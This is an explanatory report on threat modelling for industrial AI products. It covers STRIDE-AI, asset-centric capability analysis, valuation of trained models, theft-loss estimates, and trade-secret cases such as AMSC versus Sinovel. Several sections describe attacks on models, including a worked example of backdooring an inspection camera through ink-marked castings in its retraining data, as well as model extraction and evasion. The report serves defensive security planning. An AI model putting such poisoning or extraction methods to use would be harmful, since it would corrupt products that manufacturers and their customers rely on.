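# Threat modelling for industrial AI products: what a model is worth, what attackers gain and what to defend first

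## What does a threat model of an industrial AI product contain?

An industrial AI product is a machine, vehicle, component or service that a manufacturer sells or runs and that depends on a trained model to function. A threat model of such a product is a structured description of what needs protecting, who might attack it, how, and with what consequences. It works best when engineers draw it up at the design stage, when changes are cheap, and revise it as the product changes and new attacks are discovered. Threat modelling developed in software security over about three decades and has since spread to factories. *Threat modelling for industrial cyber physical systems* (Jbair, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) borrows a short formula for its purpose, which is to show who will target what, how, and why.

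Trained models make threat modelling harder because their rules come from examples instead of being written by a programmer. Anyone who can alter the examples can change what the product does without touching its code, and can do so months before the product exists. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) points out that existing risk-assessment tools miss this. They describe a computer by its software, services and file permissions, so they treat a training file like any other file. But an intruder who changes the training file can affect the resulting model's decisions on any machine that runs it.

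### Three products and the parts of a model

Industrial AI products include optical inspection cameras that sort castings into good and defective, predictive-maintenance services that use readings from customers' machines to warn of breakdowns, and driver-assistance cameras that detect lanes, vehicles and signs. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classes such systems as predictive AI, as distinct from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In March 2025 it judged that predictive systems still dominated industrial applications, though generative ones were becoming more common.

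The maker of the inspection camera first collects raw data, which here means photographs of castings. Experienced inspectors label each photograph "good" or "defective", and the labelled photographs form the training data. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, often millions of numbers, until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The model consists of these weights and an architecture, which is the layout of the calculation that uses them. On the production line, the input is a new photograph and the output is a verdict, sometimes with a confidence score. For the maintenance service, the inputs are readings of vibration, voltage or current, and the labels come from repair records that show which readings preceded a breakdown. For the driver-assistance camera, the training data is road footage in which people have marked vehicles, lanes and signs.

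Training rarely ends with the first sale. Bitton and colleagues contrast a researcher's set-up, in which one person trains a model on a fixed dataset on a single computer, with a production system. The production system keeps collecting new data, retrains the model as conditions change, and uses whichever version performs better, the new or the old. They count fifteen assets in this system, from the central data store to the monitor that tracks the model's performance in use. Retraining matters to a manufacturer because customers' data, and any data an attacker slips in with it, can keep shaping the model for years.

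Who can get access to the finished model depends on where it runs. The maintenance service can keep its model in the maker's cloud, where customers send in readings and get back only predictions. This is black-box access. The maker can also limit an attacker's query budget, the number of inputs the attacker can submit. The inspection camera's model runs in the customer's plant, on the camera or on a computer beside the line, within reach of the customer's staff and of every contractor who services the equipment. Anyone can buy a car with the driver-assistance camera, unscrew the camera and work on it for as long as they like. If they read out the weights, they have white-box access, which makes stronger attacks possible. Encryption and protected chips can prevent someone who has the device from reading out the weights.

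Product designers can partly control how much an attacker learns from black-box access to a model. Bitton and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only the model's decision from those who also see the score behind it. An inspection camera that reports only "defective" gives an attacker less information than one that reports "defective, 93 per cent".

### Assets, attackers and consequences

An asset is anything in the product or its development whose loss, exposure or alteration would harm the maker or the customer. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), by three Intel researchers, distinguishes assets that are valuable in themselves from assets that protect them. On a driver-assistance camera, the model's weights are valuable in themselves, while the cryptographic key that unlocks them is valuable only because it gives access to the weights. A threat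 model needs to include the key because obtaining it is the first step in stealing the weights.

Jbair and colleagues divide attackers into insiders, who misuse their authorised access for money, revenge or ego, and outsiders, such as criminal groups and states, whose aims are financial or political. Customers of an industrial AI product fit neither description well. For example, a plant operator is entitled to use an inspection camera but not to copy the AI model inside it.

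For each attacker, the threat model records a goal, such as a free copy of the model or a stopped production line, and what the attacker knows and can do. Bitton and colleagues separate knowledge from access. Two competitors may have the same right to query a maintenance service, but the one who knows that it uses a public model, or what kind of machine supplied its training data, has an advantage. NIST's list of capabilities includes control over part of the training data, its labels, the model itself, the source code and the inputs in use, and, more modestly, the ability to submit queries. Bitton and colleagues add a form of access that is relevant to any product with a camera. An attacker can change what a sensor records by placing an object in view, without touching a computer.

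A vulnerability is a feature of an asset that leaves it open to attack, and a threat is the violation that could follow. The consequence is the resulting harm, which Bitton and colleagues divide into security impact and operational impact. If a competitor copies the maintenance model, the security impact is the exposure of the weights and the operational impact is the loss of contracts. According to Jbair and colleagues, attacks on industrial systems put safety, productivity, profit and reputation at risk.

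### What attacks break: confidentiality, integrity, availability

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read an asset, and integrity means that only they can change it. Availability means that the asset is there and usable when someone needs it. NIST classifies attackers' objectives in a similar way, but it follows machine-learning researchers in using "privacy" for the secrecy of both the model and the data.

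Model theft is a breach of confidentiality in which someone obtains a model, or a working imitation of it, by any means without the owner's consent. One method is model extraction, in which the attacker sends inputs to the model and trains a copy, called the surrogate, on the outputs. Fidelity measures how often the surrogate's output matches the original's, whether or not the original is correct. Other attacks on confidentiality target the training data. In membership inference, for instance, an attacker finds out whether a given record was in that data.

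Evasion and poisoning are attacks on integrity. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a working model gives a wrong output; NIST cites stop signs that a vision model misclassified as speed-limit signs. In poisoning, the attacker alters training data so that the resulting model performs worse or has a hidden fault. One such fault is a backdoor, which makes the model give a wrong output for any input that contains a pattern the attacker chose.

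Attacks on availability include inputs that force the model into unusually long calculations. Bitton and colleagues note that causing large numbers of wrong predictions is also an attack on availability. A plant will switch off an inspection camera that rejects half of all sound castings, even though the camera still runs.

The assets of an industrial AI product range from the first photograph to the maker's reputation, and they do not all need the same protection.

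| Stage | Asset | Examples | Property that matters most | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Raw data | Photographs of castings, machine readings, road footage | Confidentiality | They can reveal a customer's production or a passer-by's face, and a competitor could train on them |
| Preparation | Labels | "Defective", "failed within a week", outlines of vehicles | Integrity | A false label trains the model to repeat the mistake |
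| Preparation | Process know-how | Which flaws matter, which readings precede a fault, where to set the threshold | Confidentiality | A competitor who learns it can skip much trial and error |
| Training | Weights | The numbers inside each of the three models | Confidentiality, with integrity close behind in a vehicle | With the architecture, a copy does the same work as the original |
| Training and use | Code | Training scripts, image preparation, software libraries | Integrity | An altered library can corrupt every model that passes through it |
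| Delivery | Update channel | Servers and signing keys that bring new versions to devices | Integrity | One forged update can reach every device in service |
| Use | Outputs | A verdict, a warning, a recognised sign | Integrity | People and machines act on them at once |
| All stages | Reputation | Customers' trust in the product's judgements | Integrity, at one remove | Attackers reach it through other assets, most visibly when the product misjudges |

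These are judgements, and they vary with the product. Even an accurate warning from the maintenance service is worthless if it arrives after the breakdown, so for that service the availability of outputs matters as much as their integrity. A fuller inventory should list test results separately because, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues warn, a record of where a model fails can guide later attacks.

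### STRIDE-AI: from properties to threats

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE, a widely used method of threat modelling, at Microsoft. It is named after the initials of six threats. The analyst typically draws a diagram of how data flow through a system and checks each part against all six. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) adapts the method to machine learning by redefining, for trained models, the property that each threat violates. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) extends the analysis from training data to models, architectures and hardware designs. A separate framework, also named *STRIDE-AI* (2026), deals with generative AI.

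| Property | Meaning for a trained model | Threat that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | One can verify that an output came from the model | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Outsiders cannot change or add to information at any point in the model's life | Tampering |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced a given output | Repudiation |
| Confidentiality | Use of the model exposes only the input and the output | Information disclosure |
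| Availability | The model's outputs are useful and clearly differ from noise | Denial of service |
| Authorisation | Only permitted parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Elevation of privilege |

A product could satisfy the literal wording of the confidentiality entry and still have its model copied, because model extraction needs only inputs and outputs. This gap matters to manufacturers. Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality more exactly for training data. Let *F* be the model trained on the original training set, and *F*′ a second model trained on the same set after any one record, *e*, is replaced with a random record. The training set is confidential if someone who observes *F* can infer no more about *e* than someone who observes *F*′.

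Some models fail this test because their training set is part of the model. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, classifies an input *x* by finding the most similar training example *p* and returning its label, so *F*(*x*) = *f*(*p*). An inspection camera that compares each casting with stored reference images works this way, so every plant that buys the camera also receives those images.

The analysis starts with failures and comes to attackers later. Mauri and Damiani use failure mode and effects analysis, a technique that spread from the military to aerospace and car making and that many manufacturers already use on mechanical parts. The people responsible for each asset write down what it has to do and what it needs from other assets. They then list the defects that would stop it, with their causes and effects. To help with this, they answer questions such as what the asset must never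 do, what has gone wrong with it before and what the customer would notice. A security analyst then links each failure to the property it violates, and so to a threat.

Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a predictive-maintenance system for the solar farms of Lightsource, a European renewable-energy company. Sensors at a power station measure quantities such as power, voltage and current. A data logger on site signs the readings and sends them to Lightsource, which forwards them to TOREADOR, an analytics platform from a European research project. The platform trains the model and later uses it to predict hardware failures. It sends the predictions to a dashboard at Lightsource so that staff can maintain components before they break.

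The stream of training data from Lightsource to the platform is an asset that illustrates the whole procedure. It supplies labelled examples, and it fails at this if enough examples go missing, enough false ones enter or enough labels flip. It therefore needs integrity, which tampering threatens, and authenticity, which spoofing threatens. The analyst then asks the system's developers under what conditions each threat could arise, and draws the answers as a threat tree.

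The tree for tampering has two branches. An attacker could inject readings that never came from Lightsource or flip the labels on genuine ones. The loggers' signatures prevent the first attack, so the analyst deletes that branch. They don't prevent the second, because Lightsource adds the labels after the loggers have signed. A spoofing attacker would pose as the platform to Lightsource or as Lightsource to the platform. The platform supports two-factor authentication, but if Lightsource's users log in with only a name and password, a phishing email may be enough. Mauri and Damiani rated tampering at 4.4 and spoofing at 4.0 out of ten, both "medium", on a scale they describe as suitable only for quick preliminary estimates.

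The surviving branch of the tree is useful because it shows that training data is still vulnerable between labelling and dispatch. A company that signs its sensor readings could easily assume that this data is safe.

In the same case, the 2021 paper lists nine assets of the solar system and the properties each one needs, but never includes confidentiality. It lists only integrity and non-repudiation for the weights and training settings, so model theft never comes up as a threat. The gap came from the choice of properties for this system, not from the method's general tables, since the 2022 version attaches confidentiality to model parameters and names extraction as a known attack. Leaving out confidentiality may be reasonable for an energy company that uses the model on its own plants, but a company that sells the model would overlook what may be its largest loss.

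STRIDE-AI also inherits weaknesses from STRIDE. In *TRACE*, Beyer (2026), who works for a security firm and proposes his own method, argues that STRIDE produces too many threats for any sizeable diagram, depends on the quality of that diagram and has no built-in way to rank threats. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for grading AI risks, criticises STRIDE-AI for the same lack of ranking. Beyer's sharper objection concerns people who act within their permissions. An engineer authorised to sign camera updates does not elevate their privileges by signing a doctored one. If the rules require two signatures, two colleagues can collude, and Beyer finds no mainstream method that models such combinations.

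Another objection, made by Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss in *ADMIn* (2024), is that an inventory of assets serves developers and vendors but may not suit organisations that only buy AI. They start instead from a list of published attacks on data, models and inputs, and map these onto the stages of software development. A manufacturer often belongs to both groups, because it develops and sells the inspection model but may have started from a pre-trained network whose development it did not see.

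### The asset-centric approach: from vulnerabilities to attacks

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also put assets at the centre, but they reverse the order of work. In what they call top-down analysis, the defender takes a known attack and asks whether someone could carry it out on the product. The defender has to re-examine the design for every new attack and needs to see inside systems that suppliers keep closed. In their bottom-up analysis, the defender starts from the vulnerabilities that ordinary security work has already found, asks what power over an AI asset each one would give an attacker, and then asks which attacks that power makes possible.

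This calls for finer distinctions than confidential or not confidential. The Intel researchers define nine capabilities an attacker may have over an asset. Four are forms of reading, in which the attacker can inspect all of the asset, inspect part of it, infer its properties indirectly, or only monitor whether and how often it is used. Four are forms of writing, in which the attacker can make arbitrary changes, make limited changes, influence the asset through something it depends on, or contribute to it, which means adding data without being able to read the rest. The ninth is withholding the asset from others. A stronger capability generally includes weaker ones.

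The ability to contribute data deserves particular attention because a conventional check of who may read or write a file can miss it. For example, a customer whose readings are used to retrain a maintenance model can add to the training set without being able to open it.

The analysis runs in five steps:

1. For each stage of the product's life, the defender lists the AI assets present. They fall into eight types: inputs, outputs, details of outputs such as confidence scores, datasets, weights and other model values, training and design settings, test criteria, and test results. Against each asset the defender notes which capability each vulnerability would give, and to which attacker.
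2. For datasets and models from outside, the defender writes down what an attacker may already have done to them. Records of origin, the supplier's standing or long public scrutiny can justify a milder assumption.
3. Separately from any product, an analyst breaks each known attack down into the minimum capabilities it requires. Other products can reuse this list.
4. The defender compares the two sets. An attack is in scope if the capabilities from the first two steps meet all its requirements.
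5. The defender chooses a remedy, which need not sit where the original flaw is.

A backdoor, for example, requires an attacker who can at least contribute to the training data and make limited changes to inputs in use. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues work out these requirements for a filter that screens online advertisements, but the same reasoning applies to a factory. For a camera on a networked device, they list where an attacker could interfere with the images: the scene in front of the lens, the sensor and its software, the local storage where images wait, and the connection to the central server.

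Suppose the maker of the inspection camera retrains it on images from customers' lines. A casting supplier, who controls what is in front of the lens, puts a small ink mark on sound castings. This adds marked images to the training data, which the inspectors correctly label "good". The supplier later puts the same mark on a faulty casting, which is a limited change to an input. The attack meets both requirements and is therefore in scope, although the supplier has never entered a network. A test is needed to find out whether the retrained camera would pass the faulty casting, because that depends on how many marked images were in the training data and how clearly the mark stands out. The maker could respond by checking the camera's results against a second source instead of cleaning the data and retraining. For autonomous vehicles, the Intel researchers suggest a cross-check against a laser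 distance sensor or another model.

The approach also identifies model extraction, the threat that the solar case left out. In this attack, someone who can submit inputs freely and read the outputs uses them to infer the model's weights. Any paying customer of a maintenance service has nearly that much access, so the attack appears in the comparison even if an analyst forgot to mark the weights as confidential. Not every contributor has to be an expert in AI. A hardware engineer who finds that a voltage disturbance can briefly change the weights during a calculation need only record that capability, and the comparison shows that it could make the model misjudge an input.

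The comparison can find only attacks that are on the list. Either method can take threats from catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10. However, according to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), ATLAS relies on documented attacks and prescribes no controls.

The second difficulty is that the published procedure matches each requirement against the pooled capabilities of all attackers. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise defenders to record separately what attackers with different access could do. That record is essential because, without it, the procedure could combine a service technician's access to the training data with a stranger's access to the roadside and count an attack that neither could carry out alone. Pooling is the right choice if the two might work together, and it partly accounts for the collusion that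 Beyer finds missing elsewhere.

There is little evidence for this bottom-up approach so far. Its developers demonstrate it on a document-search assistant and a programming agent, both built on language models, and were still assembling their database of attacks in 2025. They report no trial against STRIDE-AI on the same product, so the claim that bottom-up analysis copes better with a growing number of attacks is supported only by argument. They also recommend combining it with top-down analysis where the defender can see enough of the system to do both.

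The eight asset types are also limited to the technical system. They leave out process know-how and reputation, which a manufacturer has to add itself. For example, an engineer who remembers which readings precede a bearing failure can take that knowledge to a competitor without access to any file.

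## What is a model worth to the company that built it?

A manufacturer deciding how much to spend on protecting a model needs to know both what the model is worth and how much the company would lose if someone copied it. These amounts differ because the company would still have the original and could keep selling products that use it.

Valuers treat a model as an intangible asset, like a patent or a customer list. The current International Valuation Standards, *IVS effective 31 January 2025* (2024), have a chapter on such assets. SCOPE IPR's *Employing the IVS to value Intellectual Property* (2025), a set of slides from an EU cooperation project, lists three approaches. The valuer can estimate the cost of replacing the asset, the price others pay for similar assets, or the income the asset will bring.

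The calculations below use an invented company that builds inspection systems for foundries. All its figures are made up.

### Replacement cost

Replacement cost is what the company would have to spend to build an equivalent model again from nothing:

replacement cost = data + engineering + computing + validation + indirect and opportunity costs − obsolescence

Indirect costs include management and office space. Opportunity costs are the profits the company would forgo while its engineers rebuilt the model instead of working on something else. Obsolescence is a deduction for any way the existing model is worse than a new one would be. The valuer needs invoices, time sheets and estimates of what the same work would cost today.

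Grant Thornton's *Intangible assets in a business combination* (2013) lists replacement cost separately from reproduction cost, the cost of an exact replica. Replacement cost suits a model better because a competitor wants equally good verdicts and doesn't need the same weights.

*TinyMLOps* (2022), a paper on running models on small devices, traces a model's value to the trial and error of specialist developers, computing power, and the work of collecting, cleaning and labelling data. For the inspection company, these costs might be as follows.

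| Item | Cost in euros | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 600,000 | Inspectors' verdicts on 300,000 photographs, at 2 euros each |
| Rare-defect collection | 500,000 | Castings with faults that seldom occur, some of them made on purpose |
| Engineering | 720,000 | Six engineers for a year |
| Computing | 30,000 | Rented processors for training |
| Validation | 150,000 | Trials on customers' production lines |
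| Total | 2,000,000 | |

The example leaves out indirect costs, opportunity costs and obsolescence. Its total matches the 2 million euros that Bosch has quoted for one industrial model. Data accounts for 55 per cent of the total and computing for only 1.5 per cent. A competitor of the inspection company can readily rent the same processors, but would need months to gather castings with rare defects. The proportions are very different for large general-purpose models. *TinyMLOps* cites, as an extreme case, an estimate of $4.6 million for the computing needed to train the language model GPT-3.

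Replacement cost is the easiest valuation to document, but it is a poor guide to what the model earns. A model that nobody buys may have cost as much to build as one that supports the whole business. Replacement cost also changes with technology. If better public models halved the engineering work, it would fall by 360,000 euros, whatever the company had originally paid.

### Market price

A valuer who knows the price of a similar model can adjust it for differences in quality, age and permitted use:

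value = price of a comparable model × adjustment for differences

If the models support businesses of different sizes, the valuer can scale the price by sales:

value = (price of the comparable model ÷ yearly sales it supports) × yearly sales the company's own model supports

For licences, the comparable price is a yearly fee, and the valuer adds up the fees over the years the model will remain useful. All these calculations need the terms of real deals between unrelated parties, including what else the buyer received, and such deals are hard to find. The IVSC, which sets the international valuation standards, concedes in *Intangibles move to the centre of valuation* that market evidence for intangible assets is often thin. Evidence is particularly hard to find for industrial models because manufacturers usually sell them as part of a camera or a service contract.

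Published prices for cloud services give little indication of what a specialised industrial model is worth. *TinyMLOps* reports that Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 requests for image analysis such as face detection. At that rate, a foundry checking ten million castings a year would pay $15,000. That price is for a general service that many customers share, and the foundry might pay a very different amount for a model that recognises its own rare defects.

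A company's own licences are better evidence, although they can support several prices. Ford used to license software from Versata to work out which combinations of vehicle parts it could build. FindLaw's *Versata Software, LLC v. Ford Motor Company*, which reproduces a court opinion of May 2026, records three yearly prices for it. Ford paid $14.95 million in the last year of the contract, of which $10.95 million was the basic licence fee and the rest was for support. Versata then asked for $17 million to renew, and Ford declined. A valuer would have to decide whether to count support and whether an offer that the customer refused is a market price.

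### Income

SCOPE IPR describes the income approach as the most common way to value intangible assets. A draft European standard, *Exposure Draft EVS IA 2026* (2026), has separate requirements for four versions of this approach, including relief from royalty and the with-and-without method.

Under relief from royalty, the valuer imagines that the company does not own its model and has to license it from someone else. The model's value is the sum of the royalties that ownership saves:

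*V* = Σ *S*ₜ × *r* × (1 − *τ*) ÷ (1 + *d*)ᵗ

*S*ₜ is the revenue in year *t* from products that use the model, *r* is the royalty rate and *τ* is the tax rate. The discount rate, *d*, reduces future income to allow for delay and risk. The sum runs over the model's economic life, the years in which it will still bring in money. The valuer needs a sales forecast, royalty rates from comparable licences, and a judgement of how soon the model will be out of date.

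Suppose the inspection company sells systems worth 40 million euros a year. At a royalty rate of 3 per cent and a tax rate of 25 per cent, it saves 0.9 million euros a year after tax. Over five years, at a discount rate of 15 per cent, these savings are worth 3.0 million euros today. If the economic life is three years, the value falls to 2.1 million. Over five years, a royalty rate of 1 per cent would give 1.0 million and 5 per cent would give 5.0 million. Nobody can look up the right royalty rate for a casting-inspection model, so a range is more honest than a single figure. *IVAS issues Guidance Note*, from Singapore's company regulator ACRA, describes guidance for valuers on how to choose hypothetical royalty rates and economic lives and how to test the result against other assumptions.

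The with-and-without method measures the extra margin that the model brings. Margin here means revenue minus the direct costs of making and delivering what the company sells:

*V* = Σ (margin with the model − margin without it)ₜ × (1 − *τ*) ÷ (1 + *d*)ᵗ

The valuer needs a credible forecast of how the business would do without the model, perhaps based on sales of the previous generation. Suppose the inspection company earns a margin of 10 million euros a year, and would earn 8 million if it went back to software with hand-written rules. With the same tax rate, discount rate and economic life as before, the extra 2 million a year is worth 5.0 million euros today.

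The excess-earnings method reaches the model's contribution from the other direction. The valuer starts with everything the product earns and subtracts a charge for each other asset that helps to earn it, such as the factory, the workforce and the brand:

*V* = Σ (earnings − charges for other assets)ₜ ÷ (1 + *d*)ᵗ

The remainder is the model's share. The charges are hard to estimate for a camera because customers are also paying for its lens, its lighting and next-day technician visits.

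The same model is worth 2.0, 3.0 or 5.0 million euros, depending on the method. The cost and income estimates can differ without either being wrong. A competitor able to build its own model for 2.0 million would not pay 5.0 million for this one unless it expected to lose the other 3.0 million while waiting for its own to be ready. A thief also avoids that wait.

### From value to loss

Theft leaves the company with its model, its customers and most of its income. What it loses is the margin that goes to rivals because they have an equally good model sooner, together with any licence fees that the thief would otherwise have paid:

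loss = *M* × *s* × *T* + *F*

*M* is the yearly margin on products that use the model, *s* is the share of that margin the company loses, *T* is the years of development time the thief saves, and *F* is the lost licence fees. If a competitor obtains the inspection model, saves 18 months of development and takes 10 per cent of the margin during that time, the loss is 10 million × 0.10 × 1.5 = 1.5 million euros, before tax and discounting. *F* is zero because the company would never have licensed the model to a competitor.

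This calculation excludes the replacement cost of 2.0 million euros because that figure roughly indicates how much development the thief avoids, which is the thief's gain. A competitor that steals the model but sells no systems still avoids that work without taking any margin from the owner.

The share of margin lost is the least certain figure. A loss of 5 per cent for one year would cost the company 0.5 million euros, and a loss of 25 per cent for two years would cost it 5.0 million. Sales staff can narrow the range by listing the contracts due for renewal and judging which ones a rival with an equally good model could win, and which ones the company could keep only by cutting its price. Engineers can estimate the lead time from their own records and what they know of rivals' progress. If a rival has already done a year of the work, the theft saves it only the remaining six months.

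Frequent retraining shortens the period in which a stolen copy can compete. Castings change as foundries adopt new alloys and moulds, and a copy that is not retrained on new data falls behind. If the copy stopped being competitive after six months, the loss in the example would fall from 1.5 million to 0.5 million euros. This assumes that customers notice the difference and that the thief cannot steal the next version.

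A copy is also worth less if it works only with the maker's hardware or service. A model trained on images from one camera and lamp may misjudge images from another setup. According to *TinyMLOps*, developers may have to prepare separate versions of a model for different chips, and can let a maintenance model adapt to a single machine. A model adapted this way would be of little use on a competitor's machines. Customers who value repairs, updates and someone to hold responsible may stay with the original maker even when a cheaper copy is available.

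Domain knowledge is another obstacle. To use the inspection model, a thief has to know how to light the castings, where to set the threshold for rejecting them and what to do when the verdicts drift. But the company's own engineers have this knowledge, and a thief can hire them.

### American Superconductor and Sinovel

A theft of wind-turbine software offers a way to test this reasoning with figures from courts and company accounts. The case is only an analogy, because the stolen software was conventional, with rules written by programmers rather than learned from data. But it resembles an industrial AI product in that a supplier sold valuable software together with hardware to a manufacturer, which built both into its own machines.

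American Superconductor, now AMSC, is a US company that supplied control systems to Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker. Their software regulated the flow of electricity from turbine to grid. Greentech Media's *AMSC Employee Pleads Guilty to Passing Code to Sinovel* explains that one function kept the turbine running through brief dips in the grid's voltage, as Chinese grid rules had come to require. According to the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin*, in March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million for past deliveries and had contracted to buy more than $700 million of further products and services.

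GBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018) reports that AMSC had encrypted its components and was fairly sure nobody at Sinovel could have cracked the code. Sinovel instead recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who headed automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets* quotes the indictment, which put his terms at about $1.7 million for roughly six years' work, double his previous pay. On 7 March 2011 he secretly copied the source code from a computer in Wisconsin.

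A Sinovel manager who tested the code in China complained of error messages, and Karabasevic modified it to run more smoothly, according to Eco-Business' *China's Sinovel charged with stealing trade secrets*. By 2 June another manager was reporting a successful test on 21 turbines. The need for AMSC's domain knowledge had delayed Sinovel by less than three months, because it had hired Karabasevic, who had that knowledge.

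AMSC's revenue for the quarter after the theft was $9.1 million, down from $97.2 million a year earlier, the Worcester Business Journal reported. The company had also lost $186.3 million in the financial year that ended in March 2011, mostly through write-downs after it concluded that its business with Sinovel was over.

A US jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018. At sentencing that July, the court found that the theft had cost AMSC more than $550 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. The court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the legal maximum. The same week, AMSC (2018) announced a $57.5 million settlement that also licensed Sinovel to use some of the technology in its turbines. Over seven years, the case produced at least five dollar figures for the theft.

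| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least €6 million | Damage to the Austrian subsidiary, according to the Austrian indictment | Greentech Media |
| $57.5 million | What Sinovel agreed to pay to settle all commercial disputes, with a licence included | AMSC |
| More than $550 million | AMSC's losses from the theft, as the US court found | U.S. Department of Justice |
| More than $800 million | Unpaid deliveries and future orders | U.S. Department of Justice |
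| More than $1 billion | The fall in the value of AMSC's shares | U.S. Department of Justice |

The $800 million is mostly future revenue. AMSC would have spent part of it on materials and wages, so its lost margin on those orders was smaller. The fall in the share price reflects investors' view of the same lost business, so adding it to the other figures would count the damage twice. The court's $550 million is the best available estimate of the loss, and AMSC recovered about a tenth of it in the settlement.

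It is less clear how much of the lost business the theft caused. The Chinese wind market was shrinking in spring 2011 and Sinovel needed to cut costs, so it might have reduced its orders anyway. Greentech Media notes that the stolen upgrade allowed Sinovel to cancel orders. Sinovel denied the theft and blamed AMSC for late technology upgrades. The jury rejected that denial, but its verdict could not establish how many turbines Sinovel would have fitted with AMSC's products without the theft.

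The invented example assumes that many customers each decide separately and that only a tenth of the margin is at risk. Those assumptions don't hold in a case like AMSC's, where the thief was the company's dominant customer. If one customer brought in 6 million of the inspection company's 10 million euros of yearly margin, and copied the model instead of buying more systems, the company would lose 9 million euros over 18 months, four and a half times the cost of replacing the model.

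### Newer awards for industrial and vehicle software

A dispute over engine software is closer to industrial AI. In 2020 the engine maker Cummins hired C3 AI, a US software company, to develop a fuel-economy application for its X15 truck engine. Cummins ended the agreement in 2023 and announced its own AI tool that June, according to Truck Parts & Service's *Court orders Cummins to pay California company $23 million* (2026). C3 AI said Cummins had secretly hired a team in India to replicate its work. In May 2026 a Delaware jury found that Cummins had misappropriated C3 AI's trade secrets and awarded C3 AI $23.3 million. C3 AI (2026) expected further proceedings after the trial, including its own claim for higher damages.

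*Cummins Owes C3.ai $23 Million for Fuel Tool Trade Secret Theft* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $2 million for each of four secrets and $15.3 million for the code modules from the software trial. The jury rejected the claim that the final report on the software trial was a secret. Lidgett (2026), in *Del. Jury Awards AI Co. $23M In Trade Secret Case*, adds that the jury found a breach of the two companies' service agreement but awarded no damages for it. The verdict shows that code from an industrial AI project can be worth millions in court, but it does not set a price for stolen weights.

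Whether a company has valued each of its trade secrets separately can decide a lawsuit. Coleman's *Left With Nothing But an Injunction* describes a dispute in which a company lost a $75 million verdict because it had not divided its damages among its secrets. A manufacturer that records costs and earnings for each asset would be better prepared for such a dispute, and could use the same records in its threat model.

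The dispute between Versata and Ford tests the other part of the loss formula, lost licence fees. Ford developed its own configuration software while still using Versata's, and released it when the licence ended. Versata's lawyers told the jury to multiply one of the three yearly prices by the 7.5 years since the misappropriation began. The lowest gives $82.1 million, and the jury awarded $82.3 million for breach of contract. The trial judge cut the award to $3, but an appeals court restored it in May 2026. The appeals court accepted the basic fee as a sound starting point because the fee excluded support that Versata no longer had to provide.

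The jury also awarded Versata $22.4 million for misappropriation of trade secrets. The trial judge reduced that to zero because the jurors had no reliable way to determine how long Ford would have needed to develop the three stolen secrets itself. That time is the lead time, *T*, in the loss formula. Neither company had produced a figure that satisfied the judge, though each had full access to its own engineers. The appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount.

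Proskauer's *$30 Million Message* reports a similar case, in which the data company Sonrai Systems and a refuse-truck manufacturer explored building Sonrai's vehicle-information tool into the manufacturer's fleet. The relationship failed, and a jury later awarded Sonrai nearly $29 million in actual damages for misuse of its confidential information.

Sinovel, Cummins, Ford and the truck manufacturer were all customers or partners of the companies whose technology they took. Lost orders and licence fees therefore deserve more attention than they get in the invented example, which sets licence fees at zero. But four lawsuits are not a fair sample of thefts, because a supplier is more likely to notice copying by a former customer than by an unknown competitor, and has a contract with the customer to sue on.

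Courts have also disagreed with owners who equated cost or value with loss. TriZetto, which makes software for health insurers, won more than $850 million in compensatory and punitive damages from the IT company Syntel. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Approves Flexible Damages Approach in $70 Million Trade Secret Verdict* explains that an appeals court threw out the damages and rejected TriZetto's argument for counting the development costs Syntel had avoided. A later jury awarded about $70 million based on the harm to TriZetto. In another case, a company that turns supermarket food waste into fertiliser argued that between $40.7 million and $138 million would reflect the value of its process. Bloomberg Law's *Food Waste Recycler’s Damages Over Trade Secrets Affirmed* (2025) reports that the courts awarded $1.6 million.

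## Who attacks industrial AI, and what do they gain?

The likelihood of an attack on an industrial AI product depends on what the attacker stands to gain, which can differ greatly from what the maker stands to lose. A criminal who stops a production line for a ransom of 200,000 euros may cost the plant several million. A threat model therefore needs estimates of both the attacker's gain and the damage.

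### When an attack pays

An attack pays if its expected gain exceeds its cost plus the expected penalty:

*q* × *G* > *C* + *p* × *P*

*G* is the gain if the attack succeeds, *q* is the probability that it does, and *C* is the cost of trying. *P* is the penalty, which includes fines, damages and lost contracts, and *p* is the probability of having to pay it.

Suppose a rival wants to steal the invented inspection company's model, which would cost 2.0 million euros to replace. The theft would save the rival only 1.5 million, because it would still have to adapt the model to its own cameras and test it with customers. If the chance of success is one half, the expected gain is 750,000 euros. A bribe and the technical work cost 350,000 euros, and a 10 per cent chance of paying 3 million in damages adds an expected penalty of 300,000, which leaves an expected profit of 100,000 euros. If the chance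 of paying damages were 20 per cent, the rival would expect to lose 200,000. If the chance stayed at 10 per cent but frequent retraining by the owner reduced the saving to 1.2 million, the rival would expect to lose 50,000.

Sinovel's theft from AMSC looks profitable by this measure. The pay it promised the engineer, the fine and the settlement totalled $60.7 million. Sinovel came out ahead if the stolen software saved it a tenth of the more than $700 million it had contracted to spend with AMSC. The true penalty was smaller, because the settlement also bought a licence.

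The condition works best for companies and criminals, who measure their gains in money. An employee who wants revenge or a state that wants a military advantage may attack at a financial loss. For these attackers, an analyst learns more by asking what they can access than by estimating their profit.

### Attackers and their goals

| Attacker | Main goals | Usual access | Limits |
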